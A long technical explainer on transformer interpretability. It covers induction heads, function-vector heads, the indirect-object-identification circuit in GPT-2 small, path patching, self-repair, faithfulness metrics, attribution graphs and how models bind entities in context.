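Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition by where the later head uses the earlier head's output. In the table, W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and Ω₂ and W₂ are the later head's QK and OV matrices.

| Composition | The later head uses the earlier output in | Combined matrix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | its query, at the reading position | W₁Ω₂ | changes where it attends |
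| Key | its keys, at the positions it may read | Ω₂W₁ᵀ | changes where it attends |
| Value | its values, at the positions it reads | W₁W₂ | changes what it carries |

With key composition, suppose the earlier head has copied information from position k to position j. The later head's score for position j then includes the term

xᵢΩ₂(xₖW₁)ᵀ = xᵢ(Ω₂W₁ᵀ)xₖᵀ

This leaves out the earlier head's attention weight and the division by √d. The later head attends to position j because of what was at position k.

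With value composition, the two heads act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the pair carries information from two tokens back. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head, because they change the attention weights.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues divide the size of the combined matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the sizes of the two separate matrices. They then subtract the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give. In the two-layer attention-only model they analysed, the only significant composition they reported was key composition, between one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and several second-layer induction heads. They later corrected their diagram of these scores because of a software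 bug.

### The circuit on "Aunt Sally"

The simplest induction circuit works in three steps.

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head attends to "Aunt" and writes a mark into the residual stream that means "the previous token was Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query from "Aunt". Its QK matrix matches this query with the mark, so "Sally" gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "Sally" into the stream at the second "Aunt", which raises the logit of "Sally".

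Suppose the prompt has 14 tokens and the induction head gives a matching position a score of 6 and every other position 0. "Sally" then gets 403 / (403 + 13), or about 97 per cent of the attention. If the text also mentions "Aunt Mary", both names get the same score because both follow "Aunt", and the head copies a blend of the two. Some two-layer models partly solve this with a head that reaches further back than the previous token, which lets an induction head match a longer stretch of text. If the text contains "visiting Aunt Sally" and "phoning Aunt Mary", and the current sentence says "visiting Aunt", the induction head could then favour "Sally". When there is no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token and have almost no effect.

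The copying heads in one-layer models rely on statistics learned in training. An induction head instead uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, so it should also work on token pairs that never occur in normal writing. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the pattern.

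They also checked the weights. The circuit needs a matching matrix, Ω₂W₁ᵀ, that gives high scores when the two tokens are the same, and an OV matrix that copies. Both should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and in every induction head they did. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong key composition, which doesn't require positive eigenvalues, so the test could have failed.

Query composition is another way to build an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of it in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there, "Sally". This requires position information that a head can carry through its OV matrix.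 Rotary encoding doesn't supply any, because it affects only queries and keys. Models can partly recover positions from the causal mask, but the online explainer *Induction heads—illustrated* reports no known evidence that they use them for induction.

### An abrupt change in training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to improve its predictions by using the text in its prompt, without changing its weights. They measured it as the difference between the model's average loss on the 50th token of a passage and on the 500th. A difference of 0.4 means that, on average (geometric mean), the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

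"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points during training. It identified induction heads in each model by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit.

In models with more than one layer, the loss difference rose quickly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads and a visible bump in the training loss appeared in the same period. One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

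The changes in individual predictions also fit induction. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things changing at the same time doesn't prove that one causes the other, so the researchers altered the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head blends the key at every position with the key before it:

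kⱼ′ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at "Sally" now contains some of "Aunt", so a single head can perform induction without an earlier one. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning abruptly, as deeper models do, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that access to the preceding token removes the obstacle in small models, but not that larger models continue to rely mainly on induction later in training.

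The ablations are stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from models with up to six layers, and in small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. They were less certain about small models with MLP layers, where in-context learning can also depend on interactions between attention and MLP layers.

The evidence for the full-scale models includes no ablations. It also comes from only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model, compared with 200 for the small models, so it's less surprising that two changes fell in the same interval. The two changes may also have a common cause. The heads may be learning to compose in general at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still cites attention-only models for the claim that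 ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning.

In the large models, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more than repeat text. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. These examples make a broader role for induction plausible, but they don't measure how large that role is.

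After the abrupt change, the loss difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in models of very different sizes, although larger models predicted every token better. Most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, which this measure leaves out because it starts at position 50. A constant difference therefore doesn't mean that the underlying mechanism stayed the same.

### How the circuit forms

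Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this abrupt change in a two-layer attention-only model. Each training example contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then one of the characters again, and the model had to predict its label. If A and B stand for the characters, the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" should continue with "0". The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to look them up in the sequence instead of memorising them.

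The model first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other single head barely changed it. Yet the strongest head could reach about 98 per cent accuracy with the other seven disabled. The heads' contributions are additive, and the weaker heads together can replace the strongest.

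The redundancy seems to speed up learning. When any one second-layer head was the only one active throughout training, the model still learned the task, but the abrupt change came later. Several previous-token heads also fed into several induction heads, so the circuit involved more than one pair.

To find out why learning was abrupt, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping: they fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. When they clamped the first layer's computation, the change still occurred but took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything needed for matching, the loss fell smoothly as the model learned to copy. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the match between query and key, and the copying of the label to the output.

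A simplified version of their model shows why this produces a long plateau. Suppose three numbers a, b and c measure how well the parts work, and training minimises ½(1 − abc)². The push to increase a is proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers are 0.1, this is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as strong. So each part barely improves while the others are weak, and then all three improve quickly.

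The three parts also explained differences in timing. Adding character classes delayed only matching, while adding labels delayed only copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in a language model. They didn't test this, and their results come from a small model trained on a single task.

### Function vectors and few-shot tasks

Researchers also use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" can answer "short". Copying alone won't produce this answer, because "short" doesn't appear in the prompt.

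Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found a mechanism better suited to such tasks. Certain heads write a function vector, which represents a task such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

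To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced the head's output with its average and scored the head by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. To find induction heads, they measured how strongly each head attended to the expected token in repeated random sequences.

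The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no members in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. The two scores were still related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This overlap means that removing heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations, keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and keeping the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest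 model, removing either group had about the same effect.

In models with more than 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The results of Olsson and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt, because a model can get better at predicting later tokens without getting better at few-shot tasks.

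The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Function-vector heads were therefore likely to matter more for other few-shot tasks. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The more informative result is that attention on repeated random tokens was a poor guide to which heads large models need for few-shot tasks. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also distinguishes between whether a head shows the pattern and whether the model needs it, and compares removing the most induction-like heads with removing the same number of random ones.

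Induction may still help function-vector heads to develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads became strong. Many heads that later carried function vectors had high induction scores earlier in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

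They suggest that induction might be a stepping stone to the more effective mechanism, though not always a necessary one, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The heads whose induction scores fall might instead be performing induction and something else at once, with their scores falling because their attention becomes more varied. This explanation fits less well with the large effect of removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear. Singh and colleagues' method can make this kind of change during training, but they have used it only on their small model.

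### Copying tokens and copying words

Induction on single tokens can repeat any text, including nonsense. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report another group of heads that copy whole words or other units of meaning. These concept-level induction heads learn to attend to the last token of a multi-token word. If a tokenizer splits "waterfall" into "water" and "fall", the vector at "fall" can represent the whole word because earlier layers can combine the two parts.

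The two kinds of heads work in parallel. Feucht and colleagues found that token-level heads are vital for copying nonsense, which has no meaning, while concept-level heads are responsible for tasks such as translating words. When they ablated token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. This shows that the model still has access to a passage's meaning after it loses the exact wording.

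Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept-level heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning. This would help explain why removing token-level heads has little effect on many few-shot tasks. But successful translation and paraphrasing don't show how much of few-shot learning depends on these heads.

Some heads don't fully fit either group. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described scored 0.85 for attending to the expected position on random text, but only 0.20 for copying the token at that position. It attended like a literal induction head, but later layers probably had to process its output further.

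### Features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into pairs of features, which let them check what induction heads match in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the first half of the circuit was close to the textbook version. A group of heads carried information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, where it contributed to features for "the last token was Aunt".

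In the second half, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" relied more on meaning. They combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles. The information stored at "Sally" therefore includes the kind of name it is as well as the token before it.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where the selected heads used them to compute attention scores. The model still used the word "Aunt" to predict a suitable name, but it predicted generic names for an aunt instead of retrieving "Sally" from the text. Since the values were unchanged, this is good evidence that the match is necessary for the copying on this prompt.

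The researchers had to intervene on about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many, so they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending.

On the longer prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", the match for names of aunts and uncles works in parallel with a literal match on "Mary". If the prompt also mentioned a neighbour called Mary Jones, the literal match would favour "Sue" and "Jones" equally. The match for aunts and uncles could break this tie. If it added 2 to the score of "Sue" alone, "Sue" would get about 7.4 (e²) times as much attention as "Jones".

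In poetry, a match can depend on sound. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The strongest query-side feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the strongest key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV matrix then copies the line break, as it would in a literal induction head. The head therefore predicts the line break after the rhyming word, not the word itself.

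In this example, only the QK circuit is more abstract than in ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, and looser matching was common in the middle layers.

Looser matching makes it harder to tell how much in-context learning comes from induction. Literal induction explains nearly all of the loss difference in small attention-only models and contributes to it in larger ones. It explains little of few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters, at least in the families that Yin and Steinhardt tested. But their induction score measures matches between identical tokens, so it could miss a head that matches rhymes or categories. If such a head also had a high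 function-vector score, their restriction would have kept it intact when they removed the other induction heads. Their ablations are therefore good evidence against literal copying as the main source of few-shot learning in large models, but they mostly don't measure how much looser induction contributes.

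## Tracing a whole circuit through a trained model

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, and the "Alice and Bob" sentences in earlier sections are examples of it. The model has to detect that one name occurs twice and predict the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads do this and how they depend on one another. Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections responsible for a behaviour.

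They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. The method needs a second prompt in which no name repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Testing whether an early head affects a later head's query takes three steps.

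1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the early head's output from the second prompt, keeping all other heads at their saved values. Recompute the MLP layers and normalisation, and record the query that the later head would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only that query. Let the rest of the model run normally and measure the change in the logit difference.

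Keeping the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through a third head. The same procedure works for a key, a value or the final residual vector. Wang and colleagues started from the final vector, found the heads that affect it directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued back towards the input.

### Seven classes of heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each of these heads matters at only a few positions in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position.

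| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | this name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers attention away from "John" |
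| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", two groups of heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", which previous-token heads have marked as following "John". In ordinary text, an induction head would help predict "went" again, but here later heads use its output as a sign that the name is repeated.

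S-inhibition heads (S stands for the sentence's subject, "John") carry this information to the last position, "to". They put an average weight of 0.51 on the second "John", and what they write into the residual stream changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (average weight 0.59) and copy it. To check the copying, the researchers multiplied each name's vector by a name mover's OV matrix and the final matrix. The same name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse, which later work explained as copy suppression.

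The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. For example, swapping "Mary" and the first "John" reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal unchanged. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original name, an unrelated name or the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model strongly preferred "John". Position therefore matters more than the name.

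Chen and colleagues got results consistent with path patching using a method that involves no patching. They ran the model once on each of 100 prompts and traced credit for the answer backward through each run. S-inhibition heads typically ranked first among the heads feeding the name movers' queries but only tenth among those feeding their keys.

Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact while tracing the circuit. When they removed every MLP layer except the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit therefore shows how information about the names moves between positions but leaves most of the processing at each position unexplained.

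### Later work on the same circuit

Wang and colleagues didn't know what the position signal represented. Adding text at the start of the sentence hardly changed the logit difference, so they suspected the signal encoded the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

Sparse autoencoders trained on the attention layers' outputs later suggested a simpler account, in which the important features represented whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". In the example, the repeated name "John" first appeared after "and", so the name movers should avoid the name in that position.

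Researchers tested this on the two layers that contain the induction heads. They replaced these layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. Those sentences had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences, but kept the name on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93 per cent of its logit difference, on a scale where removing the outputs scores 0 and leaving them alone scores 100. When the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43 per cent. This is good evidence that distance is not the signal. However, they couldn't trace the whole circuit this way because the autoencoders for some other layers were too inaccurate.

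Franco and Crovella looked for the signals in the QK matrices. For each attention score, they kept only the largest singular-vector terms, often just two or three, and checked which earlier heads had written along those directions. Counting any overlap would have connected almost all the heads, because most earlier heads write at least something into the directions that a later head reads. The method needs only a single run. The resulting map was more detailed than earlier ones and showed redundant paths between heads.

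The 2026 method ACC++ traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco and colleagues used it to compare circuits by the connections they share. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the template's wording instead.

The split comes largely from the name mover in the earlier "Jack and Kelly" example, which looks for a "second item in a pair" feature only when the correct name comes second. In those sentences, four heads write the feature at the correct name and an S-inhibition head writes it at "to", so the two positions match. The S-inhibition head therefore directs attention to the correct name as well as suppressing the wrong one. The autoencoder analysis found the same thing in these sentences, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

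In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences shared components but often used language-specific signals. Circuits differed more between languages less closely related by family, with a correlation of 0.88 across only six language pairs. Like the work on the original circuit, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

### Self-repair

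When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Half of these already behaved like weaker name movers, while others attended equally to both names or preferred the wrong one.

It is unclear why a model would have backups. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later attention layers compensate when an earlier one is removed, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

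In GPT-2 small, part of the compensation comes from the copy-suppressing heads, which have less to suppress when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the predicted name. Without that output, the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves.

Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families and sizes when they removed individual heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Some of the compensation came from small groups of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop when the head is removed.

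Some of the compensation for a removed head came from the final normalisation, without any other component changing its behaviour. In an invented example, a head contributes 2 to a logit difference, the other components contribute 8, and normalisation divides the total by 10, giving 1. If the divisor stayed at 10, removing the head would lower the result to 0.8. But removing the head can also shorten the residual stream vector. If that lowers the divisor to 9, the result is 0.89, so normalisation has recovered almost half of the loss.

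An ablation therefore measures the loss that remains after other heads compensate, which can be far less than the ablated head contributed. Path patching to the final vector holds the other heads fixed, so it measures the head's contribution without that compensation. The name movers have a small effect when measured by ablation but a large one when measured by path patching.

### What a faithfulness score measures

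To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with its average over sentences in which no name repeats. The remaining heads produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56. Researchers call this agreement *faithfulness*. Because it compares averages, a circuit could score highly even if its logit difference were well above the full model's on some sentences and well below it on others.

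A high score also doesn't show that the circuit includes everything relevant. A circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit of 26 heads did.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and the proposed circuit contains only one. The circuit will perform as well as the full model until the researcher removes that route from both. The circuit will then fail, while the model will still reach the answer through the other route.

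Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and GPT-2 small. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

The scores also depend on how the researcher does the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

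- the size of the parts, such as heads or individual neurons
- whether to replace a part's whole output, one connection or an entire path
- the replacement value, such as zero, an average or the value from another prompt
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes to these choices significantly changed the scores for the indirect-object circuit and two others.

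Wang and colleagues described a circuit with specific connections between heads, but tested it by keeping or replacing whole heads. In this test, an induction head in the circuit can still send information directly to a name mover, even if the circuit has no such connection. Replacing every connection outside the circuit is a stricter test because it would block that route.

The replacement value can even change the task the circuit has to perform. Every sentence in the original task repeats a name, so if Wang and colleagues had averaged over those sentences, the average would have preserved the fact that a name repeats. The circuit could then have passed the test without detecting repetition. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the method as well as the circuit. The 87 per cent figure therefore means little without a description of the procedure that produced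 it.

### Attribution graphs

A head can carry many features at once, so a circuit of heads doesn't show exactly what information passes between them. Attribution graphs trace connections between features instead of heads. In Anthropic's original version, researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate what an MLP layer computes. The nodes are the transcoder features active on one prompt, and each edge shows how much one feature directly influences another.

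*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for an edge. In simplified form, for a source feature that writes to a single layer, it is

influence = zₛ (vₛ J wₜ)

where zₛ is the strength of the source feature, vₛ is the direction it writes along and wₜ is the direction the target feature reads. The matrix J describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry a change from one to the other. To calculate J, researchers freeze the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the run.

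Freezing the attention weights allows the contributions to a feature to be summed. Otherwise, strengthening a source feature could change where a head attends, and the source feature's effect would depend on all the other features present. But the graph doesn't explain the attention weights. It also sums the contributions of all the heads, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answered B. The original graph has a strong edge from the "B" in the list to the answer "B". Like the link from "Sally" in the first section, this edge doesn't show why the heads read that token. If the model had wrongly answered C, the graph could just as well have shown an edge from "C" to "C".

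Kamath and colleagues add *head loadings*, which split each edge into the contributions of individual heads. They calculate each contribution from the two features' strengths, the attention weight and the OV matrix, using the formula in the section on what heads copy. This is impractical for features many layers apart, because the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore rewrite the residual stream as autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. However, the edges through MLP layers are then no longer linear and may describe only the prompt being studied.

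In the multiple-choice example, the researchers used the loadings to identify a fairly small group of heads. QK attribution showed that these heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened this feature at option B and strengthened it at A or C, and report that the results supported their explanation. They couldn't fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the autoencoders' reconstruction errors obscured the links from the question.

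Head loadings show which heads carried the information in the original run, but not which heads would take over through self-repair if those were altered. Self-repair may be why Kamath and colleagues had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads together on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, even though they chose heads with high loadings. By contrast, scaling up the output of a single head was enough to change the answer to the question about the colour of a banana.

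### When a circuit explains a behaviour

A circuit should at least be sufficient, meaning it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, and necessary, meaning the behaviour fails without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that few circuits meet both requirements while remaining small. It estimates that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, but it gives no source, and any such figure depends on the ablation used.

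Redundancy makes it hard to judge a component by whether the model needs it. Removing the name movers barely harms GPT-2 small, even though they contribute much to its choice of name when they are present. A better explanation would include the backup heads and predict when they take over, which the current one can't do.

An explanation should also cover what each part does. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. If the position signal depends only on which side of "and" the repeated name is on, then swapping in the signal from any sentence with the repeated name on the same side should leave the answer unchanged. The autoencoder experiment was a partial test of this kind. A full test would follow every path through the model separately, which Miller and colleagues describe as often impractical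 because there are so many paths.

Another question in the survey is whether an explanation is stable when prompts change. The ACC++ results suggest that the original circuit combines at least two mechanisms, since GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. The circuit may not carry over to larger models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

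By these standards, GPT-2 small's circuit is a good partial explanation. It identifies the main route and several of the signals, but it doesn't explain the role of the MLP layers or what is missing in the completeness tests where the circuit does worst. Attribution graphs cover a much larger model in finer detail, but usually for one prompt at a time and with errors that can hide important steps.

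Predicting how a model handles new inputs is a harder test of a circuit than reproducing the behaviour researchers used to find it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model relying on repetition should struggle if both names repeat. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that "Mary" also occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4 per cent of these prompts, compared with 0.7 per cent normally and 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This confirmed the prediction, though the researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the failure, because the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which the original analysis hadn't covered.

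## How models look up what the text said earlier

In the "Alice and Bob" task, GPT-2 small only has to find the name that isn't repeated. Most questions about a text also depend on which words belong together. In "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam. What does Bob love?", the model has to retrieve the food that goes with Bob rather than the one that goes with Ann. Researchers call this the binding problem. Literal induction would give the wrong answer, "loves", because that word followed "Bob" earlier. The pairing of Bob and jam is new, so the weights can't contain it, and the model has to represent it in the residual stream.

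The causal mask lets the vector at each token include information only from that token and earlier ones. In "Bob loves jam," the vector at "jam" can include information about Bob, but the vector at "Bob" can't include anything about jam. Answering "What does Bob love?" may therefore need a different mechanism from answering "Who loves jam?"

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models give both members of a pair the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. For the kth pair in a text, made up of an entity e (Bob) and an attribute a (jam), they suggest that

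vector at e = f(e) + b(k), vector at a = g(a) + c(k)

f(e) and g(a) represent the words, and b(k) and c(k) represent the label. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the attribute whose label matches Bob's.

The researchers tested this mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They couldn't measure the labels directly, but averaging the difference between the vectors of second and first countries cancels out the words' own contributions and leaves the difference between the labels, c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's vectors and subtracting it from the second's should swap the two labels. This reduced the share of answers that matched the original text from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the labels of the names had the same effect,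 and swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same length instead changed almost nothing.

The label isn't just the token's position in the text. Rotary encoding acts inside the attention layers, so a researcher can change a token's apparent position without changing its residual stream vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed. Shifting a country's apparent position later made the model slightly more likely to choose that country, whichever person the question was about.

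The labels also work across topics. In texts with three pairs, labels taken from a task about people's favourite foods gave 80 per cent accuracy on the capitals task, against 88 per cent for the task's own labels and 31 per cent for random directions. Mixtures of known labels usually worked too, but the model confused two labels when their vectors were close together. That could become a problem in a long list, but these experiments used only two or three pairs.

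### Three mechanisms in longer lists

Later researchers interpreted the label as the pair's place in the list, such as first or second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) call this the positional mechanism, with "position" referring to the pair's number rather than the token's. They tested models on lists of up to 20 groups of two or three related words and found that the models also use two other mechanisms. The question in the table is "What does Bob love?"

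| Mechanism | Stored at the last token | What it matches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second group" | the group number stored at "jam" | in the middle of long lists |
| Lexical | "Bob" | information at "jam" that it goes with Bob | when the answer comes before the word in the question |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "jam" | "jam" itself | when the word it points to isn't in the text |

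The question "Who loves jam?" shows why the reflexive mechanism is less circular than it seems, even though it uses a pointer to the answer to find the answer. The lexical mechanism can't work here because the vector at "Bob" contains nothing about jam. Instead, as the model processes the sentence, attention copies a pointer to "Bob" forward to "jam". The "jam" in the question then retrieves this pointer from the earlier "jam" and passes it to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Bob".

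Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which each hypothesis predicts a different answer. In their example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the last token's vector from the second prompt and inserted it into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. There are four likely results:

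- "jam", if the vector stores "second group"
- "ale", if it stores "Ann"
- "pie", if it stores a pointer to "pie"
- "tea", if the inserted vector has no effect

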